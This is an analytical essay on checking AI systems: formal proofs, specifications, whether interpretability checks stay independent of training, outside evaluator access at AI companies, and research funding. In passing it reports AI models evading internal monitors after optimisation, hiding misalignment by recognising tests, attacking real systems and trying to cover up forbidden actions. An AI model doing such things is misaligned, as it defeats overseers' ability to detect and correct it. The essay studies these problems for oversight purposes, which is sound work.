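ARIA's bet on tools looks better now than it would have in 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof is 129 pages long. Claude wrote the new one in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, working largely on its own for 11 days. It used Prove2Me, a platform that divides a project into linked statements that people and AI agents can work on in parallel. By Anthropic's count, the proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, that is more than five times the size of Lean's main library.

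A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step, whether a person or a model wrote it, so nobody has to read 13 million lines to trust the result.

Researchers can use the same approach to prove that software is correct, but progress has been less dramatic. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed a person to manage the project. Yao wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026) that verified code was still so expensive that companies rarely used it in production, but that language models could speed up the work.

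Where verified software exists, it can be very reliable. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with automatically generated inputs. According to an extract on the blog jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs revealed no memory errors in the application code, but they did reveal two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered, one of them in the software that runs Lean programs.

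The proof checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean appear to accept a false proof of the theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. It shows that a machine-checked proof still depends on the checker being correct, but it doesn't show that Claude's long proof is wrong.

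All of these proofs are about what a model wrote, not about the model. A model with a hidden objective could write a correct compression program, and Lean would accept the proof that it is correct. Such a proof is useful to a developer who wants reliable code from a model that nobody fully trusts, but it gives no reason to expect the same model to answer a medical question honestly.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

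Suppose a developer asks a model for a program $f$ that sorts lists, and writes the specification "for every list $L$, the items in $f(L)$ are in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and Lean would accept a correct proof that it does, even though the program doesn't sort. To exclude that program, the developer has to add that $f(L)$ must contain the same items as $L$, each the same number of times.

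People can catch this kind of mistake when the specification is short and they know what it should mean. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so a mathematician can check that line and let Lean check the proof. A specification of helpfulness might be so long that nobody could be confident it was right. Ammann therefore expects that, as AI agents write more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People would need to spend their time checking those specifications and assumptions.

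Language models increasingly write the specifications too. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, points out that even when Lean checks a model's reasoning step by step, the model may have written the statements that Lean checks. In one of Yin's case studies, a verifier handled all 42 test cases correctly but failed in use because the model gave it the wrong subproblems. This failure doesn't depend on how good the verifier is, though the study is small and has a single author.

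For ordinary code, models can be quite good at guessing what a specification should say. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that infers general properties a program should have and searches for inputs that violate them. It found bugs in popular packages, including NumPy and Pandas. The agent tested programs rather than proving them correct, and people did extensive work to confirm the results. Code also tends to come with names and documentation that indicate its purpose.

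Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help with harder specifications by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. For harmful advice, one such case might be a chatbot recommending aspirin without the user's medical history. Finding these cases would be a good way to expose a bad definition, but people would still have to say which answer they preferred, so the specification would rest partly on the same kind of judgment as preference training.

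### Is alignment "neither solvable nor sufficient"?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann argues that no one can verify alignment once and for all. The paper makes separate claims about specification, computation and society, and the evidence for some is stronger than for others.

Großmann argues that human values don't provide a single, fixed target to specify. People disagree, their views change, and AI systems may change what people want. He also warns against calling a system misaligned just because something bad happened later. If an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000 and transformers eventually caused great harm, that harm wouldn't show that the system had disobeyed anyone. He concludes that people should judge alignment against a target fixed in advance.

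This is a strong case against a permanent specification of everything people value, but it also supports writing limited specifications, since they are targets fixed in advance. Building codes change and people argue about them, but an inspector can still check a building against the current code. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Disagreement about values is just as much a problem for preference training.

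Großmann claims that general guarantees across open-ended use are computationally infeasible, even with an agreed target. He relies on worst-case results like those for ReLU networks, which still allow proofs about particular systems, especially ones that engineers design to be easy to verify. These results also concern certification, and a model could be aligned without anyone being able to prove it. His evidence that developers can't *build* an aligned model is mostly about the failures of current training methods. He therefore doesn't establish that alignment is "not solvable".

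Properties that are hard to prove call for different remedies from properties that are hard to specify. Fermat's Last Theorem was easy to state and very hard to prove, and more capable models helped. It can be hard to specify whether a chatbot's answer to one medical question is harmful, even when BEAVER could calculate the probability of every likely answer. More computing power would speed up the calculation but wouldn't settle what counts as harm.

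Großmann also argues, more convincingly, that rare failures matter at scale. This is a reason to seek tighter bounds on failure rates and to plan for the failures that remain.

One objection to guaranteed safe AI is that its guarantees depend on the specification and the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues agree, so the disagreement is about how often people can make both good enough. Doing so seems realistic for a firewall but very ambitious for a general-purpose assistant.

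Großmann's last claim is that aligned models wouldn't be enough to make society safe. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which groups of models trained to follow Claude's constitution achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that such studies don't establish that the individual models were perfectly aligned. Still, a proof about one model doesn't automatically extend to a group of them. Guaranteed safe AI would in principle cover group effects, because its world model is supposed to include every future effect relevant to the specification. For a widely used assistant, that would mean modelling a society full of other AI systems.

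## When does a check stop being independent of the training it checks?

Developers run checks to act on the results, but acting on a result can make the same check less informative next time. If a developer trains a model to pass a check, a pass mostly shows that the training worked. A check can also lose its independence even if it is never used in training. The tool may miss the same things the model's trainers missed, or the company that trained the model may decide which checks to run and which results to publish.

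### From reading a result to training on it

Suppose a check for hidden objectives misses 10% of faulty models and never flags a sound one. If a developer trains one model, runs the check once and changes nothing in response, a pass is as strong as evidence as the miss rate implies, because a faulty model had only a 10% chance of passing.

If a developer trains many models and releases one that passes, the chance that it is faulty depends on how many of the models are sound. Olah's mulligan is an example, since developers throw out a model that fails and train another. If 20 of the models are faulty, the check should pass about two of them. If another 80 are sound, 82 models pass and only about 2% of those are faulty. If only one is sound, three pass and two of them are faulty. The check is equally accurate in both cases, so a developer who announces that a model passed should also say how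 many others failed. Running the check again won't catch the two faulty models if it can't detect their kind of fault.

A developer can also use a finding to change the training data. The Russian replies from Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, led researchers to faulty examples that a developer could remove. But say the data contain ten faults and the check can detect only five. The developer fixes those five, retrains and gets a clean result. This confirms the repairs but is no evidence about the other five faults, because the check can't detect them. The developer may also have removed only the sign that the check responds to and left the underlying problem.

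A check is least independent of training when its output becomes part of the reward. Using a check to choose among 20 models gives it 20 chances to make a mistake that matters, whereas training on its output adjusts a model thousands of times to raise the reward. Optimising against an internal monitor can teach a model to evade it, so a good reading from that monitor afterwards is weak evidence that the model is sound, for the same reason that a high score from a reward model doesn't prove that an answer is good.

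### Putting interpretability into preference training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use interpretability to predict what a preference dataset will teach a model, then change the data or the reward to keep the model from learning it. The work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company.

They treat the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as correctness or the use of bold type. To stop training from rewarding an unwanted concept $u$, the developer subtracts its score:

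$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

Here, $s_u$ measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. In the earlier example, a reward of half a point for correctness and half a point for confidence fitted every comparison. Under that reward, a hesitant correct answer and a confident wrong one both score 0.5. If the developer subtracts half a point for confidence, the correct answer leads by 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would then favour the correct one by about 148 to 1.

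This requires a measure of confidence that doesn't also respond to correctness, and someone has to suspect confidence in the first place. To generate such suspicions, Bhalla and colleagues studied Dolci, an open dataset used to train the Olmo models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's instruction examples, then trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the model's activations. Because autoencoders often split one concept across several features, they grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. They then analysed 259,842 comparisons:

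1. For each comparison and cluster, they counted the features that were active only in the preferred answer, subtracted those active only in the rejected answer, and divided by the size of the cluster.
2. They grouped comparisons whose answers involved similar concepts, ignoring which answer the data preferred.
3. They compared the average score inside each group with the average outside it. This removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as preferred answers being longer.
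4. They kept the differences that pointed the same way in both halves of the data, and had a language model describe the clusters in words.

If a cluster has four features related to refusing requests, and the rejected answer activates three of them while the preferred answer activates only one of those three, the score is −0.5. If scores like this are common in comparisons about dangerous requests but not in other comparisons, training on the data will probably make the model refuse dangerous requests less often.

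A second version groups the comparisons by prompt instead. It can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless ones.

### Did the predictions come true?

Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci's comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and measured how its answers changed. The first version's predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much clusters changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). The prompt-based version's predictions accounted for 58%, perhaps because many of its groups made up only about 0.1% of the data.

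The 90% figure is less independent than it looks, because the researchers used autoencoder features both to make the predictions and to measure the changes. The autoencoder failed to reproduce about 17% of the variance in the activations on Dolci's comparisons. Any change that training made in that part could be missing from both the predictions and the measurements.

The safety findings have better support. The method found comparisons that favoured complying with unsafe requests, and separate behavioural benchmarks confirmed that the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. It also refused fewer harmless ones. The prompt-based version found rarer problems. Some comparisons taught the model to flatter users who proposed speculative physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognise which benchmark a question came from, or add links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive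 subjects.

### Changing what the model learns

The researchers tried four ways to prevent unwanted learning:

- Data filtering removes the examples, or only the tokens, that express the concept.
- Reward shaping subtracts the concept's score from the reward.
- Activation steering strengthens the concept in the model's activations during training, which leaves less for the model to learn from examples that show it.
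- Inoculation prompting asks for the concept in the training prompt, so the model can attribute it to the request. The developer drops the request after training.

They first tested these methods on planted traits, including overconfidence, formality and a habit of bringing up goblins. To plant the traits, they changed the answers to 5% of the instruction prompts and added new comparisons for 5% of the preference prompts. These changes made the model discuss goblins in about half its answers on a standard set of tests. The methods generally reduced the traits substantially, although removing individual tokens worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness.

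They then turned to real behaviours that the model learned from Dolci, and to one that they wanted to strengthen.

| Behaviour | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy formatting, such as bold type and tables | Text search | Token filtering and reward shaping did best, but targeting one habit usually reduced others too |
| Refusing harmful requests | Benchmarks, on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters | Reward shaping gave the most consistent improvement without more refusals of harmless requests |
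| Physics flattery, fan fiction, recognising benchmarks, invented links | Language-model judges, direct questions, link counts | All four fell on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant |
| Playfulness | Language-model judge | It rose with a larger $\lambda$, while general ability fell |

For the four behaviours in the third row, the researchers report the best method for each. Some of the average improvement may therefore be luck, since choosing the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the effect.

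The failures mostly involve overlapping concepts. A detector for bold type may detect elaborate formatting in general. Autoencoder features were more specific than the alternatives, but they removed less of the formatting. Flattery was hard to reduce because the model already flattered users before DPO. Strengthening the correction eventually damaged the model's general performance. Filtering the comparisons didn't remove the fan fiction, and the instruction data contained many more examples of it.

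After training with the original version of activation steering, the researchers found that the refusal pattern they had steered had less influence on the model's behaviour. Recomputing the pattern from the trained model restored some of that influence, but not all of it. They also found a version of steering that weakened the pattern less. Even then, an auditor who planned to use the refusal pattern on the finished model would need to know what had happened during training.

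### What remains as an outside check?

The text searches and benchmarks still work as checks because they don't depend on the autoencoder. A search for bold type gives the same count however the model learned its formatting. But these are behavioural tests for problems somebody already suspects, so they can't replace a search of the model's internals for unexpected ones.

To check for concepts that the original autoencoder missed, the developer needs an internal tool that played no part in training, such as an autoencoder trained on other text and another layer, or a method that doesn't use autoencoder features. Reusing the original autoencoder could still confirm that the intended changes happened, but a clean result would be weak evidence about the missed concepts.

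Some uses of interpretability in training weaken it as independent evidence more than others. Developers who look through a dataset before training can still examine the finished model with other tools. Bhalla and colleagues' equations for steering and inoculation prompting take the concept scores from the starting model, so the correction for each comparison is fixed in advance. Training then acts on the measurement less directly than when developers continually reward a model for its readings on a monitor.

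### Should developers train on internal signals?

The argument for training on a monitor of the model's internals is that an internal signal might distinguish between learned rules that produce the same outputs. If the monitor is accurate, most of the answers it approves are free of the fault it checks for, so training on it should mostly reinforce what the developer wants. Bhalla and colleagues add that their method can find qualities nobody thought to list, whereas developers who reward a written list of qualities have to know in advance which ones matter.

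The argument against is that a developer needs trustworthy evidence at the end, and may have used it up. Say each training run has a 30% chance of producing a faulty model, and a check catches 90% of faulty models. If the developer keeps the check out of training and starts again whenever a model fails, about 4% of the models that pass will be faulty. (Out of 100 runs, 70 give sound models and 3 give faulty models that the check misses.)

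Now suppose the developer trains on the check, and it no longer catches anything. If only 2% of models are then faulty, this was a good decision. If 10% are, training on the check has removed two thirds of the faults, but the released model is more than twice as likely to be faulty as it would have been if the developer had kept the check out of training. A second, held-back check that caught half of the remaining faults would reduce the 10% to about 5%.

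These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. That uncertainty is a reason to use some tools in training and reserve others for checking, especially when a failure would be serious. Using every tool in training is hard to justify, because the developer would then have no good way to find out that doing so had been a mistake.

Test-makers already hold back behavioural tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AILuminate, a benchmark that MLCommons runs privately, keeping spare sets of prompts. It also quotes three Google DeepMind employees on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Holding back a tool that inspects a model's internals is harder, because a developer with the model's weights can often build a similar one. An outside evaluator could still keep its choice of tools and concepts private until training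 ends.

### Tools with the same blind spots

A separate tool can still make the same mistakes as the training it checks. In the experiments with planted traits, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the examples that Bhalla and colleagues used to define each trait, and GPT-4.1, a larger model from the same family, judged whether the trained models showed it. This hardly matters for a trait that is easy to recognize, such as mentioning goblins. But if both models mislabel overconfidence in the same way, training could remove only what they label as overconfidence, and the judge would report success while other kinds remained.

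Natural language autoencoders are even more closely connected to the model they examine, because the part that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of that model. If preference training had taught the model to treat a kind of manipulation as ordinary helpfulness, the copy might also describe that manipulation as helpfulness. As in the earlier error-overlap calculation, a tool's value as a check depends on how often it misses the faults that everything else missed.

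Outside investigators can run into the same problem. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

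This shows that the agents were unreliable, but not that they shared a blind spot with the agents under investigation. A second reading will catch many of their errors if those errors are random. But if similar training has taught both sets of agents to overlook the same behaviour, adding more agents won't help, and people need to read some of the original material themselves.

### Who chooses the checks?

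A company can select among checks as well as among models. If it runs ten checks on a faulty model and each has an independent 10% chance of missing the fault, on average one will miss it. A report that included only that check would make the model look sound. This can happen without dishonesty if the staff believe the other nine checks were flawed.

Outsiders can correct for this only if they can see more than the company chooses to show them. Until recently, they mostly saw material that companies had selected. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received the unredacted report, a draft internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. In the same year, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of its models and showed some testers the models' written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argued that this wasn't enough and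 that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to counter the models' awareness of being tested.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The companies then had to decide what the evaluators could see and publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

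On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

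OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms, which differ considerably.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can inspect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal systems, roughly as risk assessment staff can | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
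| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Material for a narrow review | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems | Four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
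| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Covers only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, using interpretability | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

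Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to what Amodei and Altman promised. But it excludes model architecture, which could make interpretability results harder to verify, because their meaning can depend on how the model is built.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff also have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that the evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening, but notes that none of them checks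 whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Even limited access can reveal problems that a company has missed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo's access to records of training interventions could be just as useful, because Apollo might learn from them whether OpenAI had trained a model against a monitor. It would need to know that before treating the monitor's finding no problems as evidence.

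Both companies still choose their own evaluators. Goodfire's position is the most awkward, because OpenAI wants it to help align models as well as assess them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If Goodfire's tools help to shape a model, someone else will need to examine that model with different tools.

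## Do checking and training research compete for people, compute and money?

AI companies can move some researchers and computers between checking and preference training, so the two can compete within a company. Outside the companies, much of the money for checks could not pay for the preference training of a frontier model. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have changed what their interpretability researchers work on, but mostly from one use of a model's internals to another. No public figures show how much training research this work displaces.

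### People who could do either job

An interpretability researcher writes code that runs neural networks, records their activations and tests what happens when the activations change. A preference-training researcher works with the same networks, but also designs rewards, collects comparisons and keeps large training runs stable. Someone who is good at one of these jobs could probably learn the other fairly quickly. Formal verification relies more on logic, proof assistants such as Lean and experience writing specifications, so fewer of its specialists could move straight into either job.

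Preference training also employs people who would be little help in reading activations. Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he studied the beliefs behind a philanthropic funder's priorities before leaving to help design Claude's character and constitution.

The best evidence that checking and training research draw on the same resources comes from Anthropic. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January to improve safety and security first. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical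 leads. The company evidently thinks people who train models can do useful safety work.

Much of that work doesn't check what a model has learned, though. It includes replacing outside software and fixing security problems, of which Anthropic had already dealt with more than 18,000. It also includes training work, such as improving pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments. The moves show that people can transfer from building more capable models to making them safer, but not how many transferred between preference training and interpretability.

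Some people do both checking and training research. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that develops methods and data for training Claude and also tests whether models stay honest and harmless. A researcher on that team who spends a week on an evaluation can't spend that week on training data. But if the evaluation finds a fault, the same researcher may understand it well enough to fix it, which saves the time of explaining it to another team.

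Counts of researchers are rough. Wiblin says interpretability grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability, which applies fairly simple tools to specific safety problems, had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. If that estimate is right, Anthropic's latest reassignment involves more people than worked on this approach in 2025. There seems to be no comparable count for preference training or for the formal verification of AI models. Researchers in preference training would be hard to count because they often work on other parts of training too.

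The pool of researchers is not fixed either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had contributors from AI companies, non-profits and universities. Chughtai was then at Apollo Research, and by December he had co-written Google DeepMind's announcement about pragmatic interpretability. His move took an interpretability researcher from Apollo but no one from preference training.

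Training programmes for researchers bring newcomers into interpretability. For example, the June 2026 *Circuits Updates* from Anthropic's interpretability team included a project on sparse autoencoders from the Anthropic Fellows Program. There don't seem to be any published totals of places on such programmes by subject, which would help to show whether interpretability attracts people who would otherwise have worked on model training.

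Safety work can also help a company hire. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's claim that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. If an interpretability team attracts engineers who later help with training, the training team may gain more people than it loses. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention such practices to fit in, so Amodei may overestimate the effect.

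### What does a check cost in compute?

Some internal checks, such as linear probes, use almost no extra compute. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls the linear probe "the dumbest possible technique". To build a probe for cats, for instance, a researcher averages a model's activations over many texts about cats to get a direction. The probe then measures how far new activations point in that direction.

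The model has already computed those activations, so the probe only has to multiply each one by a weight and add up the results. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 8,192 activations at the chosen layer, that takes about 16,000 operations per token, compared with about 140 billion for the model itself. A company could run thousands of probes on every conversation and add less than 0.1% to the model's computation.

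Other methods need far more compute. The table lists the compute for several kinds of training and checking in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day at a million billion operations per second.

| Work | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 |
| Training the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders | over 700 |
| Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT | 65 |
| Checking one rule on 300 prompts with BEAVER | under 0.02 |
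| Reading a 5,000-token answer in full with a natural language autoencoder | about 0.004 |

The figures for GPT-3 and InstructGPT come from OpenAI's 2022 paper. Gemma Scope is a collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that producing it used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. The last two rows are estimates. The BEAVER estimate assumes one H100 processor ran at full speed for 25 minutes, and the other assumes a 70-billion-parameter model.

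InstructGPT's preference training took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Training the Gemma Scope autoencoders took more than ten times as much compute as InstructGPT's preference training, although the Gemma models were far smaller than GPT-3. Checking can therefore take more compute than preference training. But other researchers can reuse a set of autoencoders, and an auditor may need them for only one layer.

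A natural language autoencoder takes little compute to describe one token, but the total grows quickly when auditors use it widely. Describing every token in about 16,000 answers would take as much compute as InstructGPT's training. If auditors described only 50 tokens from each answer, the same compute would cover 1.6 million answers. A monitor that runs all the time faces a stricter limit. At about 500 tokens per description, describing one token in every 500 would double the text the company's models have to generate.

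Proofs vary even more, from the minutes that BEAVER needs to exact verification that can be beyond any realistic amount of compute.

Companies now use reinforcement learning much more heavily than OpenAI did in 2022, so the comparison with InstructGPT probably exaggerates how much compute checks take relative to training. Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning on their latest models, or how much of that goes to preference training.

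### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would give 20% of the compute it had already secured to Superalignment, a new safety team. The team planned to work on both training and checking. It would use AI systems to help people judge answers too hard for them to judge alone, automate interpretability, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests could detect them.

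The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke it up. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%.

This is good evidence that safety research can lose when it competes for compute, but not that interpretability took compute from preference training, since the same team worked on both and both lost.

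The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold, that amount would be 2% of the new total. A pledge meant to protect checks from competition would have to cover what happens as the company grows, and someone outside the company would need to be able to verify it.

### Whose money?

Cash doesn't seem to limit interpretability research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day. If 60 interpretability researchers each cost $1 million a year, the total would be $60 million a year, slightly more than one day of that spending.

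The company also has plenty of money. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts its cash on hand at $131 billion in October. The share offering on 19 November raised another $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Anthropic has to book much of its computing capacity years in advance, according to the Indian Express. The newspaper cites a New York Times tally of agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional. In any given month, the company therefore has a roughly fixed number of processors to divide between customers, training and checks, however much money it has.

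The $8.95 billion doesn't show that division, because it combines the cost of developing models with the cost of running Claude for customers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of responsible AI development. That duty gives the directors a reason to pay for checks but doesn't set an amount. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later the company announced the six-week delay, which is a real sacrifice, though it mostly affects pretraining.

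Philanthropic money is scarcer and more flexible. Astral Codex Ten says "tens of millions of dollars" went into interpretability, but it gives no source and doesn't separate company spending from donations. Even $50 million would cover only about a day of Anthropic's computing, so donors could hardly pay for a frontier company's training runs. They could pay for academic research on preference training with small open models, and such projects compete with interpretability projects when a foundation chooses between them.

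A grant restricted to checking avoids the choice between checking and training research, but a company could undo the restriction. Suppose a foundation pays $1 million for outside audits of a company's models. If the company then cuts its own auditing by $1 million and spends the money on training, the foundation has in effect paid for training. The foundation could reduce this risk by funding checks that the company would not have done itself.

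Public programmes also have to choose between kinds of research. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to proof tools, but the machine learning research it gave up was meant to support guarantees, not to train chatbots on people's preferences.

### Three changes of priority

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) first describe this as a retreat from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer how a network works, and later, more accurately, as a decision about sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders had done worse at detecting harmful intent in users' messages than a linear probe, a simple baseline that also reads the network's activations.

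Google DeepMind's team later blamed part of its slow progress on its choice of metrics. For much of 2024 it tried to make autoencoders copy activations more accurately with fewer features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team learned more from tasks with a clear outcome, such as testing its prediction that probes built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data. That prediction turned out to be mostly false.

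The team's wider turn to pragmatic interpretability followed in December 2025. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that case studies influenced his thinking. The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers didn't need to understand the whole model to subtract a pattern for evaluation awareness from its activations, and when they did so, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases.

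The team said it was choosing problems by comparative advantage, which means taking the work with the lowest opportunity cost. But the main alternative it considered was more reverse-engineering, and it didn't think other people needed to stop doing that.

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities a year later. In 2023, *decomposing language models into understandable components* had described mechanistic interpretability as one of Anthropic's longest-term research bets on safety. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is concentrating on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, along with some basic science.

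Lindsey gives two reasons that directly concern checking. The first is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The second is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why.

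These decisions are evidence that interpretability projects compete with each other for researchers' time. An Anthropic researcher who spends a month investigating a cybersecurity incident can't spend that month on reverse-engineering. But the decisions are poor evidence that interpretability competes with preference training, because they mostly moved interpretability researchers to other work on model internals. If anything, Lindsey's reasons suggest that progress in training increased the demand for checks. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, so some of its work may now help the people who train models.

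### Could the same people do more good elsewhere?

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for spending less on interpretability. They say large AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billion times less. An explanation that short would have to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

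Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that disappointed. Saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model, hardly changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla does one task, but their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources.

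The argument about size is a strong objection to seeking a complete explanation of a model, but a weaker objection to checks, because an auditor may need to answer only one question. For example, a probe for harmful intent reduces a model's state to a single number, which can be useful even though it explains almost nothing else. The claim about returns has also become less convincing, because an internal check has now led Anthropic to faulty training data.

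They prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop and which also works on a model's internals. So even if they are right, most of the resources would move from one kind of white-box research to another.

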